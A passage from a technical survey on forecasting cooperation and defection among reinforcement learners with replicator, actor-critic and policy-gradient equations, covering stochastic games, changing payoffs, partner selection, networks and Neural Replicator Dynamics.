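$$Q(s,a) = u(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,V(s'), \qquad V(s)=\sum_a x(s,a)\,Q(s,a),$$

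where $x(s,a)$ is the agent's probability of choosing $a$ in state $s$. For fixed behaviour these are linear equations, which a computer can solve directly.

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*, used these values to derive an equation for *actor-critic* learners. The critic part of such a learner estimates Q-values, and the actor part shifts the action probabilities towards actions with higher Q-values. If the critic takes small steps and the actor takes much smaller ones, the Q-values reach the long-run values of the current behaviour before that behaviour changes much. Each agent then follows one replicator equation per state:

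$$\dot{x}(s,a)=\alpha\,x(s,a)\big[Q(s,a)-V(s)\big]-\alpha\tau\,x(s,a)\Big[\ln x(s,a)-\sum_b x(s,b)\ln x(s,b)\Big].$$

Here $\alpha$ is the actor's step size, and $\tau$, which Geng and colleagues write as η, acts as the temperature. With a single state, every action leads to the same long-run future, so the term for that future cancels and leaves the earlier equation for Boltzmann learners with a different time scale.

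### The batch-learning limit

A learner can also separate the two speeds by collecting a large batch of experience before each change in behaviour. In *Deterministic limit of temporal difference reinforcement learning for stochastic games*, Barfuss, Donges and Kurths (2018) let the batch size go to infinity, so averages replace random samples. They derived update equations for actor-critic learning, Q-learning and SARSA, which values the next state by the action the agent actually takes there.

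Actor-critic, SARSA and Q-learning agents behaved differently in a game with two states. The payoffs T, R, P and S are 10, 3, 2 and 0 in one state and 10, 4, 1 and 0 in the other. The state changes with probability 90% if the agents choose different actions and 10% if they choose the same one. Taking turns exploiting each other earns each agent an average of 5 points a round, more than mutual cooperation would. With a discount factor of 0.45, the actor-critic learners took turns from one starting point but defected in both states from another. From the same two starting points, the SARSA learners earned almost 5 points a round and the Q-learners clearly less. A forecast for a stochastic game therefore has to specify the algorithm and the starting point, even when all the agents learn slowly.

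Real batches are finite. *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in the Infinite Memory Limit* (Barfuss, 2020) tested batches of 50, 500 and 5,000 rounds, each over 100 changes in behaviour. The learners followed the equations more closely as the batches grew, but the largest batches required about 505,000 rounds. Replaying stored experience cut this to 5,100. That worked for a single agent but not for two, because the replay didn't account for the other agent's actions.

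### A prisoner's dilemma that damages its environment

Geng and colleagues applied their equation to a game with a prosperous state and a degraded one. In the prosperous state, cooperating costs an agent 1 point and gives the other agent 5, so the payoffs T, R, P and S are 5, 4, 0 and −1. Any defection moves the game to the degraded state, where both agents earn nothing and the game has a 5% chance each round of returning to the prosperous state, whatever they do.

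With a discount factor of 0.9, the degraded state is worth about 31% as much as the prosperous one. If both agents cooperate with probability $x$ in the prosperous state, solving the value equations gives

$$Q_C-Q_D=-1+\frac{2.48\,x^2}{0.72-0.62\,x^2}.$$

The −1 is the immediate payoff an agent loses by cooperating, and the fraction is the value of keeping the environment prosperous. The difference is about −0.9 at 20% cooperation, zero at 48% and 8.2 at 90%. Without exploration, agents that all start with the same probability of cooperating therefore end up cooperating if that probability is above 48% and defecting if it is below.

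With exploration, the rest points satisfy $\ln\frac{x}{1-x}=(Q_C-Q_D)/\tau$. Solving this for different temperatures gives four ranges.

| Temperature | Where the agents settle |
|---|---|
| Below 0.89 | At least 98% cooperation, or less than 40%, depending on the start |
| 0.89 to 1.96 | At least 98% cooperation from any start |
| 1.96 to 4.66 | At least 98% cooperation, or 51% to 58%, depending on the start |
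| Above 4.66 | About 51% cooperation or slightly less |

Geng and colleagues' own calculations fit these ranges. At a temperature of 0.5, about half of the starting points led to cooperation, and at 1.5 all of them did. At 3 and 5.5, exploration was strong enough to undermine cooperation.

In the standard prisoner's dilemma, exploration could never raise cooperation above 50%. It has a larger effect here because random cooperation keeps the environment prosperous more often, which makes deliberate cooperation more valuable, but only if the agents' discount factor is high enough.

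The forecast depends on the critic's value estimates keeping up with changes in the agents' action probabilities, which is hardest in states the agents rarely visit. If both agents cooperate 13% of the time in the prosperous state, they spend only about 5% of rounds there. Each agent updates its estimate of the value of cooperating there about once every 160 rounds. With a critic step size of 0.01, that estimate needs roughly 16,000 rounds to adjust, so the action probabilities must change over a much longer period.

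### Games without a lasting forecast

Geng and colleagues also proved that, without exploration, these equations have no asymptotically stable rest point at which every agent mixes its actions in every state. They plotted a set of starting points by the log-odds of each action. The set can change shape as the agents learn, but a weighted measure of its volume stays constant, so the set can't shrink to a point. Agents can still converge to full cooperation or full defection, because those lie infinitely far away on the log-odds scale.

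Geng and colleagues use a two-state version of matching pennies, in which one agent wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. The roles swap in the second state, and the state changes whenever the first agent plays heads. With a discount factor of 0.5, simulated learners stayed close to the equation's predictions. At 0.95 they followed the predictions at first and then diverged, even though the actor's step size was 100,000 times smaller than the critic's. The equation itself is chaotic at 0.95, and its predicted paths separated when the researchers shifted each starting probability by 0.001.

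A temperature of 0.1 removed the chaos, and all ten starting points tested led to even mixing. A forecaster who finds no stable rest point should therefore run the equation from several nearly identical starting points. The forecast is reliable only while the resulting paths stay close together.

### Conditions for stable cooperation

In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng and colleagues derived simple conditions for ε-greedy Q-learners. Their agents can act in both the productive state and the degraded state. Cooperating always costs an agent $c$. It gives the other agent $b_A$ in the productive state and a smaller benefit, $b_B$, in the degraded state. Mutual cooperation leads to the productive state, and any defection leads to the degraded state.

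Suppose both agents cooperate in both states. An agent that defects once saves $c$ now, but the next round takes place in the degraded state, where its partner's cooperation brings $b_B$ instead of $b_A$. With rare exploration, cooperation is therefore stable when

$$\gamma>\frac{c}{b_A-b_B}.$$

If the agents cooperate only in the productive state, one defection leaves them in the degraded state with both defecting. Because this consequence is harsher, cooperation requires only $\gamma>c/b_A$. With benefits of 5 and 2 and a cost of 1, the threshold falls from 1/3 to 1/5.

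The harsher policy is fragile when agents explore, much like grim trigger. At an exploration rate of ε = 0.01, it is stable under the exact conditions only for discount factors between about 0.20 and 0.985. At the same rate, cooperating in both states is stable for any discount factor above about 0.34.

Always defecting is also stable under rare exploration, so cooperation can last under these conditions, but agents won't necessarily reach it. In simulations with a discount factor of 0.999, agents that started out defecting learned to cooperate in both states. Geng and colleagues attribute this change to random variation in batches of 64 rounds, which the averaged equations leave out.

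They found a similar condition for groups of $k$ agents that contribute to a shared pool. The pool multiplies contributions by $r_A$ in the productive state and $r_B$ in the degraded one. Each defector adds $1/k$ to the probability of degradation, and recovery requires everyone to cooperate. Full cooperation is stable if

$$k<r_A+\gamma(r_A-r_B),$$

provided that $\gamma(r_A-r_B)$ is at least 1. With multipliers of 2.8 and 1.2 and a discount factor near 1, the largest stable group has four members.

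Some environments change gradually instead of jumping between states. *An Evolutionary Computation Framework for Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Mean-Field Environmental Feedback* (2026) represents the environment as a number from 0 to 1 that changes with the agents' average behaviour. In one version, cooperation dominates when the environment is poor, and the game turns into a prisoner's dilemma as the environment improves. The forecaster must then add an equation for the environment and solve it together with the agents' equations.

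### Comparing the settling time with the speed of outside changes

When an operator or a market changes the payoffs, the agents' behaviour doesn't determine when the next change comes. The forecaster can start by comparing the time between changes with the agents' *settling time*, the time they need to get most of the way to a rest point.

When Cross learners are near full defection in the standard game with payoffs divided by 5, cooperation falls to 37% of its earlier level every 5 time units, or 500 rounds at α = 0.01. When Boltzmann Q-learners update both Q-values equally often, a disturbance to the log-odds fades over roughly $1/\alpha$ rounds, or 100 rounds at the same α.

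Suppose two such Q-learners play the standard game at a temperature of 1, and an operator repeatedly switches a 3-point bonus for cooperating on and off. Without the bonus, cooperating earns $1+y$ points less than defecting, where $y$ is the other agent's probability of cooperating. With the bonus, it earns $2-y$ points more. If either game stayed fixed for long enough, the agents would settle at 23% cooperation without the bonus or 77% with it. If the forecaster averages the two games, the advantage of cooperating is $0.5-y$, and the predicted cooperation rate settles at 50%.

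The table shows what the equation predicts when the bonus is on and off for equally long.

| Rounds in each phase | Range of cooperation |
|---|---|
| 10 | 48% to 52% |
| 100 | 34% to 66% |
| 1,000 | 23% to 77% |

A forecaster can average the payoffs if they switch much faster than the agents settle, or treat each phase as a separate game if they switch much more slowly. At 100 rounds per phase, both methods give the wrong range, so the forecaster has to put the actual payoff schedule into the replicator equation and solve it step by step.

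### When averaging is safe

*Replicators in Fine-grained Environment* (2009) gives a mathematical basis for averaging the payoffs. It splits the population shares into a slowly changing part and a small, rapid wobble roughly proportional in size to the length of the payoff cycle. When the cycle is short, the equation for the slow part uses the average payoffs. *Polymorphism in rapidly-changing cyclic environment* (2019) uses the same method and again arrives at a replicator equation.

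Averaging payoffs is less safe when types reproduce in large, separate steps. *Unfair and Anomalous Evolutionary Dynamics from Fluctuating Payoffs* (2018) shows that fluctuations can turn one game into another, because the arithmetic and geometric averages of the payoffs differ. For example, suppose each type multiplies by its payoff every generation. A type whose payoff alternates between 1 and 3 averages 2 but grows only threefold over two generations, so a type that always earns 1.9 takes over, because it grows 3.61-fold in the same time.

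A change in payoffs can also have a permanent effect if the game has more than one basin of attraction. In the earlier population of tit-for-tat and always-defect, tit-for-tat spreads when its share is above 1/7 if matches last five rounds on average. Suppose technical failures cut matches to one round half the time. If the failures are brief and frequent, the threshold in the average game is 1/3, so a population that starts with 60% tit-for-tat ends up all tit-for-tat. But if the first failure comes at the start and lasts more than about 1.65 time units, tit-for-tat's share falls below 1/7 and keeps declining after normal matches resume.

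### When agents track a changing game

In *Multi-agent online learning in time-varying games*, Duvocelle, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2018) studied games with continuous actions, such as setting a price. They proved that a wide class of learners stays close to the moving equilibrium if the games are *strongly monotone*, a condition that gives each game a single equilibrium towards which the players' incentives point.

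Agents without exploration can fail to track even slow changes, because their preferences keep growing while one action earns more. Two Cross learners that start at 50% cooperation and play the scaled standard game for 50 time units, or 5,000 rounds at α = 0.01, end up cooperating about once in 38,000 rounds. If the payoffs then change so that cooperating earns 0.2 more than defecting, in the equation they take another 5,300 rounds to return to 50%. Real learners would probably never return, because they would hardly ever try cooperating. In Geng and colleagues' actor-critic equation, exploration prevents this by making old preferences fade over about $1/(\alpha\tau)$ rounds.

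When payoffs change about as fast as the agents learn, the errors can also be larger than in the bonus example. *Synchronization in Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games Triggers Divergence from Nash Equilibrium* (2024) studies games in which one player's gain is the other's loss and the payoffs change in a cycle. When the speed of learning matches the speed of the cycle, the players move away from equilibrium, and even their average behaviour over time doesn't converge. A forecaster who finds similar speeds should therefore vary both speeds slightly and check whether the result changes.

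### Exploration that falls during training

Reducing exploration during training changes the rest points even if the payoffs stay fixed. How quickly behaviour responds depends on the algorithm. A Boltzmann Q-learner computes its action probabilities from its Q-values and the current temperature, so a lower temperature affects its next action. In the standard game, cutting the temperature from 1 to 0.3 immediately reduces cooperation from 23% to 1.6%. Cooperation then rises to 3% as the Q-values adjust to a partner that cooperates less. The earlier equation for the log-odds $L$ assumes a fixed temperature. If $\tau$ changes, the forecaster has to add the term $-L\dot{\tau}/\tau$ or track the Q-values directly.

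An actor-critic learner stores its preferences separately, so its behaviour responds gradually. It takes roughly $1/(\alpha\tau)$ rounds to settle, and this time grows as the temperature falls. A schedule that is slow enough at the beginning can therefore be too fast near the end, and agents may keep preferences they formed much earlier.

In the game with a damaged environment, all agents approach near-full cooperation if the temperature stays between 0.89 and 1.96 for long enough. They keep cooperating as the temperature falls further, even though defection becomes stable again below 0.89. If training starts at 0.5 instead, agents that begin by mostly defecting never pass through this range, so they have no chance to recover.

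For ε-greedy agents, the forecaster can check the stability conditions at each exploration rate. The simulations in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* reduced ε from 1 to 0.01. With Geng and colleagues' payoffs, cooperating in both states is stable when

$$3\gamma(2-\varepsilon)^2>4.$$

At a discount factor of 0.999, cooperation becomes possible once the exploration rate ε falls below about 0.85. Always defecting is stable at every exploration rate in the schedule.

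### Incentives when rewards change

Designers sometimes prevent defection by letting agents reward or penalise one another. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) showed in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* that an incentive that works at one level of game rewards can fail at another. They trained agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and in three grid-world games about collecting coins or apples. The games' rewards rose steadily, jumped in steps, shrank towards zero or oscillated.

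One existing method, MATE, has agents exchange tokens of fixed value. Under ideal behaviour, mutual cooperation brings each agent two tokens, and a lone defector loses one to the cooperator. Altmann and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma has payoffs 0, −1, −2 and −3. If a token is worth 1 and all the original payoffs grow by a factor $k$, the advantage of cooperating is

$$u_C-u_D=1-k+2y.$$

At the original rewards, cooperating is better than defecting if the other agent cooperates at all. Once rewards have doubled, it is better only if the other agent cooperates more than half the time, and once they have tripled, it is never better. In the schedule with steadily rising rewards, rewards double after 1,000 of the 4,000 training periods and triple after 2,000.

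In the prisoner's dilemma, MATE lost cooperation both when rewards rose and when they shrank. The formula doesn't explain the loss when rewards shrank, because it predicts that cooperation becomes more attractive as $k$ falls. The ideal payoff table therefore leaves out something about how the agents learn or exchange tokens.

Altmann and colleagues' own method, DRIVE, replaces fixed tokens with differences in the agents' rewards. If one agent repeatedly exploits another, the exchange in effect swaps their payoffs T and S. With the standard payoffs, cooperating then earns $4-y$ more than defecting, and multiplying all rewards by a positive constant can't reverse this advantage. DRIVE kept cooperation high under the first three kinds of change. Cooperation dipped when the oscillating rewards came close to zero, but soon recovered. DRIVE relies on agents reporting their rewards truthfully,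 and Altmann and colleagues don't prove that learning converges.

Agents without incentives were unaffected by the changes because the training code normalised their returns to the same mean and variance in each period. This removes the effect of adding a constant to all rewards or multiplying them all by a positive number. Without normalisation, a change of scale can affect cooperation even if the game remains a prisoner's dilemma. For example, doubling the standard payoffs cuts cooperation from 23% to 10% for Boltzmann Q-learners at a temperature of 1. The forecaster should therefore check whether the code normalises returns before treating a change in reward scale as harmless.

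## Forecasting for large groups and for agents that choose partners

Modeling each agent in a group of a thousand learning agents would require a thousand coupled replicator equations. If the agents share a learning rule and meet at random, a forecaster can instead track the distribution of their cooperation probabilities. The spread of that distribution affects how fast cooperation collapses and, when agents can leave partners who defect, can determine whether it collapses at all.

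### Following the whole distribution

In a large group with random meetings, every agent faces the same average opponent. A Cross learner that cooperates with probability $x$ therefore changes at the speed

$$v(x,t)=x(1-x)(u_C-u_D),$$

where $u_C$ and $u_D$ depend on the group's average cooperation. If all the agents start alike, the one-population replicator equation is enough.

If they start apart, let $p(x,t)$ be the density of agents at probability $x$. Agents move smoothly along the line from 0 to 1, so the number in any narrow interval changes only when agents enter at one end or leave at the other. The *continuity equation* expresses this:

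$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial t}=-\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\big[p(x,t)\,v(x,t)\big].$$

The product $pv$ is the flow of agents past $x$. Where more agents flow in than out, the density rises.

*The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games* derives this equation for infinitely many agents and several learning rules. For Q-learners, the distribution is over Q-values instead of probabilities. All agents must use the same rule with the same settings, and agents with the same policy must receive the same reward. The equation does not account for chance, and the paper warns against applying it to mixed populations or to networks.

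### Cross learners in a public goods game

The paper's main example is a public goods game, a prisoner's dilemma for many players. If a share $\psi$ of the group cooperates, a defector earns $1.5\psi$ and a cooperator earns $1.5\psi-0.5$. A defector therefore always earns 0.5 more than a cooperator, even though everyone earns 1 if all cooperate and 0 if all defect.

Group size affects this incentive. In a group of $n$, an agent's own contribution raises $\psi$ by $1/n$, so defecting gains only $0.5-1.5/n$. The gain is 0.125 in a group of four and zero in a group of three, so a group of three has no dilemma.

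The paper reports solutions of the continuity equation for Cross learners from four starting distributions. Average cooperation always fell, but the distributions changed in qualitatively different ways. Part of the explanation is that every agent's log-odds of cooperating fall by 0.5 per unit of time, so an agent that starts out more cooperative than another stays more cooperative. The table shows the result for two groups that both start with 50% cooperation on average.

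| Time | Every agent starts at 50% | Half start at 90%, half at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 27% | 40% |
| 4 | 12% | 28% |
| 8 | 2% | 7% |

Averaging the agents' speeds gives the general rule for the mean $m$:

$$\dot m=-0.5\,\big[m(1-m)-\mathrm{Var}(x)\big].$$

More variance means a slower collapse. If half the agents always cooperate and half always defect, the variance equals $m(1-m)$ and the mean $m$ stays at 50%.

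The researchers compared the equation with 100 simulations of 1,000 agents and found that it described average behaviour well. Boltzmann Q-learners in the public goods game settled at about 70% defection. The earlier rest-point formula predicts 73%, given their temperature of 0.5 and an advantage of 0.5 for defecting.

The equation also worked in a coordination game, rather than a social dilemma, in which agents choose between Mac and Windows computers. Mac is the better choice once more than a third of the group uses it. When about 28% of the group started with Mac, Cross learners all moved to Windows, while Q-learners moved to Mac. The rest-point formula explains the difference: at a temperature of 0.5, Q-learners have no rest point where most of the group uses Windows.

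### Chaos in games with many players

In larger games, learning may never settle. *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (Galla and Farmer, 2011) studies randomly drawn two-player games with 50 actions per player. Its learners follow the replicator equation with exploration when steps are small. Learning usually converged when one player's gain was close to the other's loss and the players forgot old payoffs quickly. Fast forgetting acts like a high temperature. When the players' payoffs were unrelated and memory was long, behaviour often cycled or became chaotic. In one chaotic run, the probability of an action fell as low as $10^{-72}$ between bursts of frequent use.

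*The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (Sanders, Galla and Farmer, 2016) extended this to games in which each payoff depends on everyone's action. As the number of players grows, the range of settings that leads to a single stable rest point shrinks towards zero. With little exploration, games tend to be chaotic when players' interests are opposed and to have many stable rest points when they are shared. Some runs looked chaotic for a long time and then suddenly settled. The mathematical result assumes a very large number of actions, and it is hard to check by simulation for big groups because a game with ten players and ten actions each has 100 billion payoffs.

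Neither paper studies social dilemmas. Their random games generally have no dominant action, whereas the prisoner's dilemma has one, which limits how much cooperation could vary under chaotic learning. Suppose Boltzmann learners play the standard prisoner's dilemma, and each agent's reward is its average over all opponents. Defecting earns 1 to 2 points more than cooperating, so in the replicator equation the log-odds of cooperating end up between $-2/\tau$ and $-1/\tau$. At a temperature of 1, every agent ends up cooperating between 12% and 27% of the time. Any cycles or chaos would have to stay within that range, however many agents there are.

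Chaos is more likely when agents choose among many strategies for a repeated game, because often none of those strategies dominates. A forecaster can test for chaos the same way as in the chaotic stochastic games of the previous section.

### The number of neighbours

Hussain and Belardinelli found that adding agents need not cause instability if each one interacts with only a few others. Their agents play a separate two-player game with each of $k$ neighbours and add up the rewards. The payoffs are random, with a correlation $\Gamma$ between neighbours that runs from −1, where one's gain is the other's loss, to 0, where the payoffs are unrelated. In the limit of many actions, learning becomes unstable if

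$$\frac1k<\left\langle\frac{1}{\left|\tau/\bar x-k\Gamma\chi\right|^2}\right\rangle.$$

Here $\bar x$ is an action's rescaled probability at the rest point, $\chi$ measures how strongly behaviour responds to a small lasting change in payoffs, and the angle brackets denote an average over random games. The total number of agents doesn't appear in the condition. For unrelated payoffs the condition becomes $\tau<\sqrt{k\langle\bar x^2\rangle}$, so the temperature needed for stability grows with the square root of the number of neighbours. Each agent has two neighbours in a ring of fifty and 49 in a fully connected group of fifty, so the fully connected group needs a temperature about five times as high.

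In simulations of 50 agents playing a version of rock-paper-scissors, a temperature of about 0.3 was enough on a ring, but the fully connected group needed a much higher one. These are competitive games, so the condition doesn't predict whether agents in a social dilemma will defect.

In a dilemma, however, it matters whether agents sum or average their rewards. Summing over four neighbours in the standard game makes the advantage of defecting four times as large. At a temperature of 1, this lowers cooperation at the symmetric rest point from 23% to about 1.7%.

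### Networks of agents that can retaliate

Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026), in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, tested interaction networks in a prisoner's dilemma. They trained 32 deep Q-learners. Each learner saw its current opponent's last action, so it could retaliate. In every round, agents met randomly chosen neighbours. Each run lasted 100,000 rounds on one of 300 randomly generated networks.

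Denser networks produced more defection. When each possible link existed with a probability above 20%, most runs ended in complete mutual defection. In another set of networks, agents had four neighbours on average, and only the arrangement of links varied. Mutual defection stayed below 60% of interactions when the average shortest route between two agents was longer than 3.5 links, but exceeded 90% in some networks where that route was shorter than 3 links.

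Son and colleagues suggest that an agent with many neighbours is less likely to meet the same strategy twice in a row, which weakens retaliation much as a lower discount factor would. They also suggest that defection spreads faster when routes are short. They didn't derive an equation, so their results indicate the direction of these effects but not a threshold for other agents.

### Leaving partners who defect

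Agents can also avoid defectors by changing partners. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) derives equations for agents that do this under a fixed rule. The rule, *Out-for-Tat*, keeps a pair together only if both cooperated. Otherwise, each agent draws a new partner at random from the whole group. A cooperating partner brings an agent $b$ points, and defecting brings the agent an extra $c$ points, with $b$ larger than $c$. Each learning episode lasts $H$ rounds.

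The agents have no memory and learn by policy gradient, a method that shifts probabilities towards actions followed by higher total rewards. On average, an agent's probability of cooperating follows

$$\dot x=2\alpha x^2(1-x)^2\,\Delta G,$$

where $\Delta G$ is the total advantage of cooperating over an episode. For two rounds it has a simple form. Suppose the average member of the group cooperates with probability $m$. If the agent defects in round one, it gets a new partner, who cooperates with probability $m$ on average. If the agent cooperates, a partner with probability $y$ stays with probability $y$ and is otherwise replaced, so the expected cooperation in round two is

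$$\mathbb{E}\big[y^2+(1-y)m\big]=m+\mathrm{Var}(y).$$

Cooperating therefore brings a better partner only if the members of the group differ. It costs $c$ in each of the two rounds, which gives

$$\Delta G=b\,\mathrm{Var}(y)-2c.$$

With $b=3$ and $c=0.1$, cooperation rises if the variance exceeds 0.067. If two groups both start at 50% cooperation on average, cooperation rises in a group split between 90% and 10%, which has a variance of 0.16, but falls in a group split between 70% and 30%, which has a variance of 0.04.

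The variance of a probability can't exceed 0.25, so cooperation can rise in two-round episodes only if $b>8c$. (Russell and colleagues state the condition as $b>4c$, which doesn't follow from their formula.) With the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a better partner is worth at most 1 point in round two, while cooperating in both rounds costs at least 2, so Out-for-Tat can't rescue cooperation there. Longer episodes make it easier. From the inequality in their proof, it is enough that

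$$\mathrm{Var}(y)>\frac{c}{b}\cdot\frac{H}{H-1},$$

which lowers the threshold in the example from 0.067 to 0.037 for 11 rounds.

The opposite rule, under which pairs stay together only after mutual defection, gives the same two-round formula, because it keeps defectors paired with each other. If pairs always stay or always separate, the average equation leads to full defection. Fixed partners don't help these agents because they have no memory and so can't respond to a defection.

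### Whether the cooperation lasts

Rising cooperation eventually reduces the variance, because agents bunch together near full cooperation. Russell and colleagues prove that in the average equation, cooperation stops rising before everyone cooperates. For two-round episodes, it stops rising when $b\,\mathrm{Var}(y)=2c$. This level of cooperation is stable if a fall in cooperation would increase the variance and a rise would reduce it.

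The same balance can stop a decline in cooperation. Suppose half the agents start at 99% cooperation and half at 90%, with $b=3$ and $c=0.1$. The variance is only 0.002, so cooperation begins to decline. But the agents at 99% learn far more slowly, so the gap between the halves widens. Solving the equation shows that the decline stops when one half is still near 99% and the other is at about 47%.

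Chance makes the outcome less certain. Russell and colleagues added a term for random variation to the continuity equation and compared it with 30 simulations of 1,000 agents over five million episodes. In one comparison, a cooperating cluster formed alongside a defecting one even though the starting variance was 0.05, below the threshold of 0.067. When all agents started at exactly 50%, a larger step size was enough to support a cooperating cluster, because random updates spread the policies out. The average equation would have wrongly predicted a complete collapse.

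For the version with chance, Russell and colleagues prove that cooperation rises at first if $\Delta G$ is positive and the step size is small enough. They also prove that at least one steady distribution exists, but universal defection is one, so this doesn't guarantee lasting cooperation. Their model draws new partners from the whole group. In a real market, cooperators might already be paired up, which would leave mostly defectors to choose from.

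### What to measure

A forecaster should record each agent's cooperation rate, not just the group average. Short records exaggerate the spread. If every agent cooperates half the time and the forecaster watches each for three rounds, the apparent variance is about 0.083, enough to predict rising cooperation in the example above when the true variance is zero. With $w$ independent rounds per agent and an observed variance $V$, a corrected estimate is

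$$\mathrm{Var}(x)\approx\frac{wV-m(1-m)}{w-1}.$$

The forecaster also needs a log of who meets whom, including how many partners each agent has, how often it meets the same one again and whether its rewards add up across partners. These meeting patterns can change during training. In *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas* (Zhang and Zhao, 2026), agents with fixed cooperating or defecting roles learned where to move on a ring. When only the cooperators learned, they gathered in dense clusters around the resource they produced. When the defectors also learned, at the same rate, the clusters were much weaker. A log from early in training could therefore misrepresent later meetings.

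A forecaster can test whether agents can avoid defectors by comparing two rates: how often an agent's next partner cooperates after the agent has cooperated, and how often after it has defected. The comparison should be made within each agent, because cooperative agents may meet other cooperators for reasons unrelated to their latest action. In the two-round model, cooperation grows only if the difference between the rates exceeds $2c/b$.

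Letting agents choose partners doesn't ensure cooperation if it also helps defectors find victims. In a second experiment, Son and colleagues let their 32 agents learn whom to play. Mutual cooperation became common when agents saw only a candidate's recent actions. When they also saw the candidate's identity, mutual cooperation made up less than 30% of interactions if they saw only its last action, and more than 50% if they saw its last five or ten. Their explanation is that a defector needs to learn to exploit only one partner, while a popular cooperator has to learn to retaliate against many. A forecaster should therefore check what agents know about potential partners, as well as whether agents can leave their partners.

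## Forecasting for neural networks and language models trained by reinforcement

Developers usually train neural networks and language models with policy gradient, the method used by the partner-choosing agents above. In a two-action game, it moves cooperation in the same direction as the replicator equation, but much more slowly when an agent almost always plays the same action. A network that cooperates 99% of the time can therefore look stable while its cooperation is slowly declining. Networks also learn in ways the equation leaves out. None of the language-model experiments described below began with a replicator forecast.

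### The policy-gradient equation

A network's last layer gives each action a score, called a *logit*, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. With logits $\psi_C$ and $\psi_D$, the log-odds of cooperating are $L = \psi_C-\psi_D$. The agent's average payoff is $J = x\,u_C+(1-x)\,u_D$, and policy gradient moves each logit in proportion to its effect on $J$. Raising $\psi_C$ slightly raises $x$ at a rate of $x(1-x)$, and raising $\psi_D$ lowers it at the same rate, so

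$$\dot\psi_C = x(1-x)(u_C-u_D), \qquad \dot\psi_D=-x(1-x)(u_C-u_D).$$

Subtracting gives $\dot L = 2x(1-x)(u_C-u_D)$. Since $\dot x = x(1-x)\dot L$,

$$\dot x = 2x^2(1-x)^2(u_C-u_D).$$

Russell and colleagues derive this equation from the average update of REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) gives an equation for any number of actions, from which this one also follows. This equation has an extra factor of $2x(1-x)$ compared with the replicator equation. The factor is 1/2 for an agent that cooperates half the time and about 1/50 for one that cooperates 99% of the time.

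The difference comes from how much an agent learns from a rare action. When an agent that cooperates 99% of the time happens to defect, its log-odds change about 50 times as much under Cross learning as under REINFORCE, for the same reward and step size. This larger change makes up for the rarity of defection, and REINFORCE has no equivalent correction.

### The slow start

In the standard game with payoffs divided by 5 and equal starting probabilities, the equation becomes $\dot x=-0.4\,x^2(1-x)^2(1+x)$. The table compares the two equations, with one time unit equal to $1/\alpha$ rounds.

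| Fall in cooperation | Replicator equation | Policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% to 99% | 5.8 | 1,130 |
| 99% to 90% | 6.1 | 120 |
| 90% to 50% | 6.4 | 19 |
| 50% to 10% | 8.7 | 27 |

With α = 0.01 under policy gradient, cooperation takes about 12,000 rounds to fall from 99% to 90%, but only 1,900 more to fall to 50%. In the first 5,000 rounds it falls only to about 98.3%, which an observer could easily mistake for noise.

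Near full cooperation, the time until collapse is roughly $1.25/(1-x)$ units. Cooperation therefore lasts about ten times as long when the defection rate is ten times lower, which wasn't true for Cross learners. This sensitivity to the defection rate also makes the timing hard to forecast from a small sample. If an agent defects 10 times in 1,000 rounds, its true defection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%, so the collapse could come after anywhere from 70 to 260 units. Under the replicator equation, the same uncertainty shifts the forecast by only about 3 units. For a model with open weights, an analyst can avoid the sampling error by reading the probability of each action directly from the network's output.

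Despite the slow start, cooperation is not safe. Two Cross learners with α = 0.1 that start at 99% cooperation had a 72% chance of never defecting again. For REINFORCE learners that reinforce on the whole reward, each round of mutual cooperation reduces the chance of defecting by much less than for Cross learners. After $n$ such rounds, each agent's chance of defecting is about $1/(100+0.12n)$. These chances add up to infinity, so one of the agents is certain to defect eventually. The chance that neither defects in the first 1,000 rounds is about 2 in a million.

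Large networks rarely train with plain gradient steps. Many use Adam, an optimiser that divides each step by the recent size of the gradient. The gradient is small when the agent is nearly certain, so Adam partly cancels the slowdown that occurs there. The analyst should therefore fit the time unit to early training data and check whether the log-odds fall steadily, as in the replicator equation, or slowly at first and then faster.

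### Neural Replicator Dynamics

Hennes and colleagues designed an algorithm, Neural Replicator Dynamics or NeuRD, that removes the extra factor. Ordinary policy gradient, when it can evaluate every action, changes the logit of action $a$ by

$$\alpha\,\pi(a)\,\big[q(a)-v\big],$$

where $\pi(a)$ is the action's probability, $q(a)$ its estimated value and $v$ the average value of the agent's current behaviour. NeuRD drops $\pi(a)$. In a two-action game the log-odds then change at a rate of $u_C-u_D$, which gives back the replicator equation. In code this means changing one line, so that the gradient no longer passes through the softmax. With a single state and a table of logits instead of a network, the algorithm is identical to exponential weights.

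The motivation was that policy gradient adapts slowly when the game changes. In one test, a learner with a third action that always lost played matching pennies against an opponent that chose heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. By the time the opponent switched, policy gradient had made the newly correct action so rare that its logit hardly rose afterward. Policy gradient's shortfall against the best fixed action grew in proportion to the length of the game, while the shortfall of exponential weights stayed constant.

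Hennes and colleagues then trained two-layer networks on two small poker games and the card game Goofspiel, flipping the sign of all rewards every 330,000 iterations. Across 40 random initialisations, NeuRD came closer to equilibrium than policy gradient in all three games. These games are zero-sum, so the results don't show what happens in a social dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, the replicator equation implies that NeuRD's faster adaptation would lead to faster defection, with cooperation falling from 99% to 90% in 6 units of time instead of the 120 it would take under policy gradient.

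To keep this speed when the agent sees only the reward for the action it took, NeuRD must divide by that action's probability, much as frequency-adjusted Q-learning takes larger steps for rarer actions. *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2022) points out that this increases the variance of the updates, and proposes a cap that can be set to give softmax policy gradient, NeuRD or anything in between. With a cap, the replicator forecast fails for actions rarer than the cap allows for.

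### Parameters shared across situations

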